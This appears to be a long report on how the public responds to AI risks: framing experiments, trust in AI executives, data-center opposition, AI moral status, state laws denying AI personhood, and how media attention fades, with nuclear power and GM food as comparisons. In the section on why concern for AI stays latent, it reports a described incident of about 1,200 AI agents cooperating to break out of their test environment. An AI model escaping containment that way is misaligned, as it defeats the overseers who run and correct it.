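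Experts were hard to persuade in a randomized study too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and randomly gave each one of four readings. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who worries about losing control of AI. The others were a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction.

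Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Several experts complained about extrapolating from graphs, and one saw "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research worried less about catastrophe, and suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The Harvard results offer some support for this, since newcomers there became more worried. But the worry could also come first, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety.

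Wording seems to matter less than content. Critics often argue that language that makes AI sound human misleads people about what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about AI. Some versions said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control and expectations about jobs, the evidence favored little or no difference between the versions. The result for the other measure was inconclusive.

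Another 97 people read articles about AI's catastrophic dangers. They lost confidence in safety testing, and their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the articles had changed that view than if they hadn't. But the evidence on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though that was closer to the articles' subject. A frightening text may make people more negative about AI in general without convincing them of its particular argument.

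### Do framings change support for regulation?

The largest trial found that a pessimistic message increased demand for government action but not people's willingness to act themselves. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most participants read one of three statements by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for technology, the pessimistic one warned of lost jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

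In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement made people much more likely to mention job losses, especially if they had started out optimistic, but it didn't make them think their own jobs were in greater danger. People can apparently want action on a harm they expect to affect others rather than themselves.

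Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a choice of three real petitions. Around 45% of the control group said they would sign one, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on that share. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about three percentage points. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign, and just over half of those chose the balanced petition. A campaign that frightens people about their jobs could therefore persuade them without leading many to act.

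Positive framings of AI also persuade people. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that a message about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Framing can therefore help companies that oppose regulation as well as campaigners who support it.

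### What happens when people hear both sides?

In real debates, people hear rival framings. The best-known research on this is by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) tested arguments about limiting urban growth and about allowing an extremist group to hold a rally. One set of participants rated the strength of each argument, and others then saw different combinations. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving people close to where their own values would have put them. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often, and a weak argument could backfire when it appeared beside a strong opposing one.

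This suggests that repeating a warning about extinction won't persuade many people who find it weak, and that industry advertisements could cancel out a strong case for regulation. Battiston and colleagues' trial allows a rough comparison of the two sides because it included a balanced statement. If the optimistic and pessimistic arguments had been equally strong, combining them should have raised demand for intervention by about 2 points, halfway between their separate effects of −2.6 and +6.7. The actual rise was 4.0, so the pessimistic side may have been stronger, although a gap that small could be chance.

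How much a framing persuades people depends partly on when they hear it. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion they had formed.

Changes in opinion about AI seem to fade in the same way. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025 and found no difference between the groups. The follow-up was smaller, but it would probably have detected the original gap of about nine points between the optimistic and pessimistic groups. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government had also given people other things to think about. So a single alarming story is unlikely to matter months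 later, unless the coverage continues or another story appears shortly before a vote.

### Does the messenger matter?

People tend to find a speaker more persuasive when the message goes against the speaker's own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was quite persuasive when he argued for more powerful courts, but not when he argued for weaker ones.

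Warnings from the heads of AI companies are harder to judge. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone seems to be hurting the business, so some people hear candor. But the same warning also presents the product to investors and customers as extraordinarily powerful, so others hear marketing. Even costly actions can be read both ways. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic restricted a release in April 2026. The company presumably gave up some sales, but it also got publicity for building something too dangerous to sell freely.

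Many people are already suspicious of AI developers. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. At the *Newsweek* webinar, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, described the industry as asking for regulation that doesn't do too much. Mills also reports that a political network backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and other investors launched with about $100 million to influence AI policy. Voters who know about this spending have a reason to doubt an executive who asks for rules.

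A warning can spread fear even when the speaker lacks credibility. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor at the same event, said that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had added to public anxiety. Someone can believe the warning, distrust the executive giving it and conclude that the company should not be building the product.

Independent experts may be more persuasive. The experts who took part in Field's study found Russell's reading the most convincing of the four. But the readings made different arguments, so the result can't show how much his reputation helped. A proper test would attribute the same warning to different people, such as a chief executive, a professor and a worried parent.

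The political side that people associate with a technology may matter too. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found that conservative Americans trusted AI less than liberals did for important tasks such as driving and medical diagnosis, because they saw it as riskier. By 2026, Republicans were less worried than Democrats about most AI harms. The questions differed, but the change suggests that conservatives' greater caution about new technology did not permanently determine their views on AI.

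### Why do data centers attract wider fears about AI?

Data centers give people a visible target for a fear that is otherwise vague. Brent Buchanan, who heads the polling firm Cygnal, told the webinar that people in focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some apparently wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance or help companies collect their personal data. When they heard that data centers support GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be built.

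Mamo heard something similar on the campaign trail. He said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and were not angry about one particular thing AI had done. Lack of control is one of the qualities Slovic and his colleagues linked to dread. People can feel this way about a data center even if the building is fairly harmless, which may be why facts about GPS did so little to reassure them.

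These are a pollster's and a campaign adviser's recollections, and neither gave figures for how many people felt this way. People can also object to data centers for exactly the local reasons they give. Persily thought that wider worries about AI affected how people saw data centers, but warned against dismissing concerns about electricity bills, water and the environment as irrational. A company might win a town over by paying for its own power supply if bills are the main complaint, but cheaper electricity may not help if the complaint is about losing control.

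Opponents can influence whether a data center gets built. Nora's neighbor has no vote on how fast companies develop AI, but she may get one on whether a company can build a data center down the road. In November 2026, voters backed restrictions almost everywhere they had that chance. Blocking a data center would do nothing about Nora's chatbot, though, and the company could still build somewhere else.

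## Why does AI moral status draw less attention, and could that change?

Most Americans say it would be wrong to mistreat an AI system that could suffer, but few seem to treat this as an urgent problem. Nobody can show that such a system exists, and people are more worried about what AI might do to them. Companion chatbots could draw more attention to the issue by giving people an AI they feel they know. Meanwhile, four American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, mostly for reasons that have little to do with whether it can feel.

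### How did the question reach the news?

In February 2022, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". In June, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote in *The Economist* that such networks were making strides towards consciousness. Weeks later, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine insisted that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient (able to have good and bad experiences) and needed legal protection. Google fired him, and the dispute started a worldwide conversation, as Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) recount in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.

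Company policy brought AI moral status into the news in 2025. In April, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced research on "model welfare", or whether AI systems have interests that their makers should respect. In August, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned that "seemingly conscious AI", systems with the outward signs of consciousness, would lead people to campaign for AI rights even if the systems felt nothing.

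Anthropic went further in 2026. In its January constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, the company says it is not sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", something whose interests count. In February, it held a "retirement interview" with an old model, Claude Opus 3, and then gave the model a blog because its answers included a wish to keep publishing. In September, Suleyman (2026) attacked both steps in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had also banned abusive behavior toward its models.

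Some powerful institutions have denied that AI systems have feelings. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical that AI systems do not feel joy or pain (Ford, 2026, *What should AI be to us?*). The Associated Press stylebook tells journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". Many American newsrooms follow the stylebook, so this guidance could make their reporters less likely to ask whether AI systems have moral status.

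### Is attention really lower?

AI moral status almost certainly gets less attention than other AI harms, though the evidence is indirect. The large counts of AI news described earlier have no category for wrongs done to AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis and colleagues cite another analysis of AI news that proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and enthusiasm for faster progress. None of these is about harm to AI. If such stories were common, researchers would probably have needed a category for them.

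The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. In mid-2023, 72.4% of American adults agreed that AI safety was one of the most important issues in the world, but only 29.8% agreed that the welfare of AIs was one of the most important social issues.

Both figures are probably inflated, since people could agree with every statement. In the same survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, a much larger share than called it likely in the 2026 poll for *The Argument*. But both statements about importance had the same format, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

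### What do Americans think about sentient AI?

The AIMS survey has published results from three samples, each representative of American adults: 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 between May and July 2023. In the April and May 2023 sample, 18.8% said that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% said that none was, and 39.0% were not sure. These shares had not changed significantly since 2021, even though the LaMDA story and the release of ChatGPT came in between. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating for whether AIs have feelings rose slightly, from 33.7 to 36.5.

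Many people have apparently not settled on whether AI could ever be sentient. In the survey, 23.8% of respondents said it never could, but when the same sample guessed how many years it would take, only 10.0% said it would never happen. At least one person in eight therefore seems to have called sentient AI impossible and also either given a date for it or said it already existed.

People were more protective when a statement specified that the AI was sentient:

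| Statement | Agreed about all AIs | Agreed about sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% |
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| I support welfare standards for them | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| I support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | 29.3% | 35.6% |

People can agree with every statement about sentient AIs without ever expecting to meet one. It is more surprising that 60.7% object to torturing any AI, since most people in the survey didn't think current AI was sentient. Some of them may be less concerned about the AI than about the kind of person who would enjoy torturing it.

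Before the 2021 survey, the researchers and a group of online forecasters predicted the results. Both underestimated how much moral concern people would express for sentient AI, but not how threatened people would feel by AI. The median forecaster expected 24.4% of people to support a ban on developing sentient AI, but 57.7% did. If the forecasters were wrong because people agree with almost any survey statement, they should have underestimated the feeling of threat too. Support for a ban is harder to interpret, because a ban would appeal both to people who feel threatened by sentient AI and to people who worry about what could happen to it.

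These results are three years old, and millions of people have talked to far more humanlike systems since then. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, who put the chance of AI having some form of inner experience within a decade at roughly one in four. The survey measured experts' expectations, so it can't show whether the public has become more concerned.

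### Why does the concern stay latent?

Campaigns usually need a victim, and people don't agree that a chatbot can be one. Nora's parents can show a reporter how little their daughter sleeps, but not that deleting her chatbot would hurt it. Even the chatbot's pleading proves little. Suleyman points out that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, so its expressions of uncertainty are "not evidence of anything". A chatbot's denials prove little too, because a company could just as easily train it to say that it feels nothing.

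Experts can't identify a victim either. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. Suleyman thinks consciousness probably depends on biology, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the idea of conscious chatbots, according to Sandle (2026) in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*. Naaman and Pasquale doubt that any experiment could settle the question, since someone would still have to decide whether the quality it measured amounts to consciousness. Disagreement about extinction could narrow as AI systems grow stronger and people see how they behave, but disagreement about consciousness may persist.

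The people most likely to see a mind in a chatbot also have mixed motives. Nora wants to keep hers, probably because she would miss it. She might not want to hear that it was a captive who worked every night without pay. In the AIMS survey, 47.9% of respondents supported a global ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. If that ban were applied to a chatbot that its users believed was sentient, they could lose a product they love.

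Concern for AI also competes with fear of it. An AI system is both a possible threat and a possible victim, and if Hilgartner and Bosk are right, people will deal with the threat first. Suleyman argues that an AI trained to believe it has rights may be impossible to control. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents worked together to break out of their test environment, and asks readers to imagine that they had also felt unfairly imprisoned. As far as anyone knows, those agents didn't believe they had rights, so the incident shows that AI can be dangerous, but not that such a belief would make it more so.

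Some campaigners against catastrophic risk agree with Suleyman. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting personhood to the most advanced AI systems would be disastrous. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. But Ford reports that some researchers consider attention to AI welfare good safety practice, because a well-treated system would have less reason to rebel.

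### Could companion chatbots make it a mass issue?

The best reason to expect more attention to AI moral status is that people respond to language as a sign of a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long and varied conversation was a person. People may respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer program, just as they can still see a face in what they know is a cloud.

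But people can think an AI has a mind without thinking it can suffer. Freire and colleagues distinguish *agency*, such as planning and self-control, from *experience*, such as pain and pleasure. In the 2023 AIMS survey, people gave AIs an average of 67.1 out of 100 for thinking analytically, nearly twice their rating for having feelings. People might therefore respect the abilities of an AI that gets better at office work without feeling much sympathy for it.

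The moral status of AI companions may draw more attention. In the AIMS survey, respondents rated how much moral concern people should show for different kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Humanlike companion robots averaged 3.34, just behind exact digital copies of human brains (3.43) and well ahead of "complex language algorithms" (2.90). A companion chatbot is a complex language algorithm with a name and a personality, so people's sympathy for it may depend a lot on how its maker presents it.

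If a popular movement forms, it will probably start by opposing cruelty to AI. In an earlier experiment that Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues cite, people rejected most of eleven proposed rights for AI, such as free speech and the right to sign contracts, but accepted protection from cruel treatment. A ban on abuse would also restrict users much less than a ban on unpaid work. In another study, 46% of 167 undergraduates said they would sign a petition for robot rights, whether a human or a robot asked them. However, few of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition actually did.

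The organized movement is still small. Nearly 300 people attended a conference on AI consciousness and welfare in Berkeley in September 2026. In an informal poll there, nobody ruled out that current AIs have experiences, so the attendees were far from representative of the public.

### Which states deny AI legal personhood?

State legislators have given AI moral status more formal attention than most voters have. *Legal personhood* is the ability to hold rights and duties under the law. Corporations have a limited form of it, so a legal person doesn't need feelings. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems personhood, declare them non-conscious, or both. Four of those states passed laws, and a Kentucky legislator announced another bill later in September.

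| State | Status | What sponsors wanted to prevent or protect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Prevent legal rights for nature and animals |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Get ahead of AI's unexpectedly fast growth |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Prevent people from "weaponizing" personhood |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Protect human rights and dignity |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, died in the Senate in 2026 | Prevent companies from blaming accidents on AI |
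| Wisconsin | Failed in 2026 | Prevent marriage to AI, among other things |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | Protect the special status of humans, made in God's image |
| Washington | Listed as pending in June 2026 | Prevent legal rights for rivers |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | Prevent people from using AI to escape criminal liability |

The earliest bills were hardly about AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, a state representative responded with a bill against personhood for a list of nonhuman things that included AI, weather and atmospheric gases. The Regulatory Review found the same list of eleven categories in bills in South Carolina and Missouri, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

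Newer bills focus on AI, but their supporters often justify them by citing other AI harms. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), which introduced their state's bill, cited the suicides of teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, also wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". The House passed the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate passed it 26 to 6, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

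Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill to deny AI personhood, packaged it with one to protect minors from chatbots. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes him as saying that AI "is a man-made tool" and should have no more rights than a hammer. The House passed the personhood bill 94 to 2. It died in the Senate, but most of Oklahoma's other AI bills stalled too, so its failure doesn't show that senators wanted AI to have rights. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quotes Maynard as saying that he may bring some of the ideas back.

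Ohio's bill goes furthest, declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property, running a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). All three witnesses at its first two hearings spoke in favor, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. One was from the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarizes a report on all the state bills, describes almost no organized opposition to them and little input from experts on AI or consciousness.

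### How could these laws settle the question early?

AI has no legal rights in the United States, so the four laws change little for now. They mainly limit judges, who can extend American law case by case and might otherwise one day treat an advanced AI system as a person for one narrow purpose, such as holding it responsible for a contract. Supporters of that change would now have to win over a majority of legislators. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the state laws or bills it examined has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law for taking power away from the courts, and the case is pending.

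The votes were also far more lopsided than public opinion. About a quarter of Americans in the AIMS survey supported legal rights for AIs in general, and 39% weren't sure whether any AI was sentient. The legislators who passed a ban by 93 votes to 2 did so before many voters had formed a view. Pody openly wanted to set these distinctions "while AI is still in its infancy".

There is a reasonable case for legislating early. AI Frontiers opposes the broad bans but grants that some rights would be dangerous. If AI systems could vote, for example, a company could copy its own system millions of times and win elections. Such a right would be much harder to take away once people had come to love their chatbots. A narrow ban on AI voting would prevent this without ruling out every other legal status. Legislators who prefer a broad ban could make it expire after ten years, or require a review if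 a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed.

The four laws leave more room to protect AI than their critics sometimes suggest. They deny AI personhood, but animals aren't legal persons either, and cruelty laws still protect them. Tennessee could keep its law and still make it illegal to torment a chatbot. A declaration that AI cannot feel, like the one in Ohio's bill, would be a bigger obstacle, because anyone who later proposed a cruelty law for chatbots would first have to argue that the state was wrong.

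## How did attention to the dangers of earlier technologies rise and fade?

News coverage of an alarming event usually falls back within weeks, but fear of the technology behind it can last for decades. Americans turned against new nuclear plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and stayed opposed long after news coverage had faded. Many Europeans rejected genetically modified food, while Americans mostly ate it without much thought. Worry about climate change has faded and returned several times, and it now divides Republicans and Democrats. Experts also predicted public alarm about nanotechnology that never developed.

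### What is the issue-attention cycle?

The best-known theory of how attention fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs. He published *Up and Down with Ecology* in 1972, when Americans had suddenly started to worry about pollution. A blog post, *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reprints much of the article. Downs thought that public interest in a problem has little to do with how bad the problem is at the time. Instead, it goes through five stages, nearly always in the same order:

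1. A bad situation exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. The situation is often worse at this point than it will be when they do.
2. A dramatic event, such as a riot, alarms the public. People also become enthusiastic, because politicians promise that they can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost. Often millions of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog.
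4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By this time, another problem has usually reached the second stage.
5. The problem enters a "twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs that the government created during the alarm usually survive, and the problem gets more attention than it did before the cycle began.

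Downs listed three features of problems that tend to go through the cycle. Only a minority of people suffer from the problem themselves, usually less than 15%. The arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem isn't exciting, or no longer is. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, explains that people consume news partly as entertainment, so a problem has to stay dramatic to hold their interest. Downs's example was the urban riots of the 1960s. When television stopped showing riots every night, people lost interest in what had caused them.

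Downs expected interest in pollution to fade more slowly than interest in most other problems because pollution was visible, it threatened almost everyone, and the public could blame it on a small number of companies.

### Does the cycle fit the evidence?

Downs's theory of the issue-attention cycle is so flexible that it's hard to test. He let each stage last for any length of time and said that some major problems skip the cycle altogether, so almost any rise and fall in attention would fit. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) also noted that he relied on his impressions of the environmental movement rather than measurements of attention. It added that he didn't make clear whether people realize the costs of solving a problem before or after the government acts. If they realize afterward, there is already an agency whose staff and clients will defend it.

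Peters and Hogwood tested the theory by counting changes to the organization of the US federal government from 1933 to mid-1982. They found 2,071 cases in which the government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, 67% of the changes in environmental agencies came in the 1970s, and none came before the 1960s. Some areas peaked twice, such as natural resources, where 26% of the changes came in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and 29% in the 1970s.

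The evidence also fits Downs's claim that attention settles at a higher level fairly well. In five areas, including defense and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing is an exception. Its agencies changed 16 times in the 1930s and, after a peak in the 1940s, about 16 times a decade. The federal government also grew over this period, which would have raised activity in many areas anyway. A count of agencies measures what officials did, so the public could have lost interest much sooner.

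Some issues never reach the second stage. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* reports that the discovery of Rice's whale didn't set off a cycle of news attention, even though the species is close to extinction. The same article cites research suggesting that broad topics like climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely, and that some issues go through alarm and disappointment several times. *COVID-19 Discourse on Twitter in Four Asian Countries* reports that news coverage of the H1N1 flu pandemic followed different patterns in South Korea and the United States, with South Korean coverage going through five phases of rising and falling attention.

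Researchers also disagree with Downs about why interest fades. He stressed the cost of solutions, while *A topic among others*, based on interviews with Finnish journalists about COVID-19, describes "issue fatigue", in which reporters run out of new angles and sources, editors turn down their stories, and the audience gets tired of the subject. If people lose interest in AI harms because solutions look expensive, a cheap remedy could revive it. If they are tired of hearing the same things, a new development could revive it even without a remedy, and AI companies produce new developments every few months.

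### A simple model of fading coverage

A short formula gives a rough description of how coverage declines after an event:

coverage = baseline + peak × 2^(−t/h)

The baseline is the number of stories a week in quiet times, and the peak is the number of extra stories in the busiest week. The time since that week is t, and the half-life, h, is how long the extra coverage takes to fall by half.

Suppose newspapers normally publish 100 stories a week about chatbots and children, and a girl like Nora dies. In the busiest week, they publish 900 more. With a half-life of two weeks, the extra coverage halves four times in the eight weeks after that peak, to 900 ÷ 16, or about 56 stories a week, which brings the total to about 156.

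Doubling the peak to 1,800 extra stories a week would delay the fall to 156 stories a week by only two weeks, from week eight to week ten. Repeated events would do much more to sustain coverage. If an event as big as the first happened every eight weeks, coverage would average about 484 stories a week, even if reporters dropped each event just as quickly.

A small change in the baseline can matter more than either. The original burst adds about 3,070 stories in total. If it also raises the baseline from 100 to 150 stories a week, because some newspapers now have a reporter covering chatbots, the higher baseline adds another 3,070 stories in a little over a year and 50 more each week after that.

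Real attention tends to fall faster than this at first and then more slowly. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes research on songs, films, patents and scientific papers in which the sum of two exponential curves, one fast and one slow, best fit the yearly data. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths. It modeled mentions as a constant level plus a burst, which in the news shrinks in proportion to t^(−1.34), where t is the number of days since the death. Each halving of the burst therefore takes longer than the last. The burst halves between day 14 and about day 23, and between day 100 and about day 168.

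The deaths also show why the baseline needs a separate term. After 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter, the burst of mentions had shrunk below the constant baseline. *Dynamics of Media Attention* (2014) likewise found that simple exponential growth and decay fitted news mentions of people poorly, and that over longer periods people appeared in the news more often after their peak than before it.

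### How fast does attention fade?

Researchers have measured the decline in attention for subjects from hashtags to national political issues. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues analyzed the most popular hashtags in about 43 billion tweets (*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, 2019). An and Kwak followed news topics in 196 countries (*What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time*, 2017). García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri counted visits to Wikipedia articles about air crashes (*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, 2016).

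Three projects focused on the United States looked at larger stories. *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (Lugos and Gruppi, 2026) studied coverage of six disasters and six violent attacks. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) sorted 4.2 million online articles into stories and found 98 "media storms", stories that lasted at least a week and were covered heavily by several outlets. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) identified 88 peaks between 2008 and 2025 in news coverage or Google searches on nine political issues, such as abortion and gun control.

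| Subject | What researchers measured | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Popular hashtag in 2016 | Time among the 50 most used on Twitter | 11.9 hours (average) |
| News topic | Days in a row among a country's top ten | 1 day (median) |
| Air crash | First phase of the decline in Wikipedia visits | 3–10 days |
| Disaster or attack | Time until coverage returned to normal | About 10 days |
| Media storm | Length of the whole story | 11 days (median) |
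| Political issue | Length of a peak in news or searches | 1.7 months (average) |

Attention lasts longer for broader subjects, but the methods exaggerate the difference. Conway and colleagues used monthly data, so no peak could be shorter than a month, and 65 of the 88 peaks lasted exactly one month. They also compared each month with the trend around it, so a lasting rise in interest would become part of the trend instead of counting as a peak. The longest peak began in May 2022, when someone leaked the Supreme Court's draft decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and lasted seven months.

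Public attention to an issue can keep returning even if no single burst lasts. News coverage of gun control peaked six times, mostly around mass shootings, and no peak lasted more than four months. Advocates who missed one chance could reasonably expect another, though they couldn't know when.

García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that for plane crashes with more than about 40 deaths, readers of English Wikipedia paid more attention when more people died, but their attention didn't fade any more slowly. For the same number of deaths, a crash involving a North American airline drew nearly 50 times as many readers as one involving an African airline. An AI disaster in a poor country might therefore do little to alarm people in the countries where most leading AI companies are based.

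A scheduled event can bring a story back into the news. Of the 98 media storms, 13 peaked on or after day 15, and eight of those were building up to an event reporters could anticipate, such as a verdict, an election or a vote in Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd, peaked 48 days after the story began, when the jury found Chauvin guilty. Lugos and Gruppi also found that, a month after violent attacks, the remaining coverage had turned toward legislation and suspects. A lawsuit against a chatbot company could likewise bring coverage back at the verdict, years after a child's death.

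People also seem to be losing interest in topics faster. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that the average popular hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, a drop of about a third. Peak popularity was no higher. Attention to films, Google searches and Reddit discussions changed in a similar direction. In the researchers' model, topics compete for a limited amount of attention, and the faster people produce and consume posts about a topic, the sooner they get bored with it. The researchers found almost no such change in visits to Wikipedia or in scientific citations, where people may be looking for knowledge more than novelty.

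These findings cover single topics, and hashtags are especially short-lived. An AI scandal will probably leave the headlines faster than it would have in 2013. But the findings are weak evidence of how long people will worry about AI, since a person can forget every scandal and still end up distrusting the companies.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power had few critics in the press at first. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American television news, newsmagazines, cartoonists and columnists had described it since 1945. A framing they call "progress" dominated the early decades. In this view, the atom could destroy the world or provide it with plentiful energy, and sensible people would choose energy. When fuel partly melted in a reactor near Detroit in 1966, the national press gave the accident little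 coverage.

Fuel also partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and that accident became a national crisis. The reaction differed largely because opponents of nuclear power had spread several rival framings during the 1970s. One was that nuclear power was a "runaway" technology, which people had built but could no longer control. Another was "public accountability", in which companies put profits ahead of safety and officials let them. A third, the "devil's bargain", was that people had accepted cheap electricity and would later suffer terrible consequences.

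According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, people came to interpret the Three Mile Island accident mainly in terms of runaway technology and public accountability. *Time* magazine put the reactor on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Journalists then looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants, which gave them new stories once the accident itself was no longer news. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis on three decades of antinuclear rhetoric, identifies four successive framings and concludes that such rhetoric has to be maintained. That fits the contrast with an earlier accident of the same sort, which happened before critics had prepared the public to interpret it and had little effect.

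The change in opinion lasted much longer than the news about the Three Mile Island accident. In polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed in 1994, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents until the accident, but opponents were in the majority a few years later. Antinuclear framings dominated for about two decades. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union strengthened them, and Big Think dates the start of their reversal to 2001.

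Further accidents helped sustain public fear of nuclear power, as did routine conflicts with plants' neighbors, over permits for new plants, and over waste that still had no permanent disposal site. But fear was only part of the reason construction stopped. American orders for reactors had collapsed before 1979 because of high costs and slower growth in demand for electricity.

Opposition to nuclear energy didn't last either. In Gallup's polls, 62% of Americans favored it in 2010, 44% did in 2016 and 61% did in 2025. The drop came well after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan, and at a time when energy was cheap, so the accident probably wasn't the only cause. Opposition rose in much of the world after Fukushima, but there was no sustained rise in France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country. People may find it harder to turn against a technology they already rely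 on for electricity.

### Genetically modified food

American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans and corn on a large scale in 1996. In March of that year, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease". The new crops therefore reached Europe at a bad time for their makers, because Europeans had just learned to distrust the officials who were telling them the crops were harmless.

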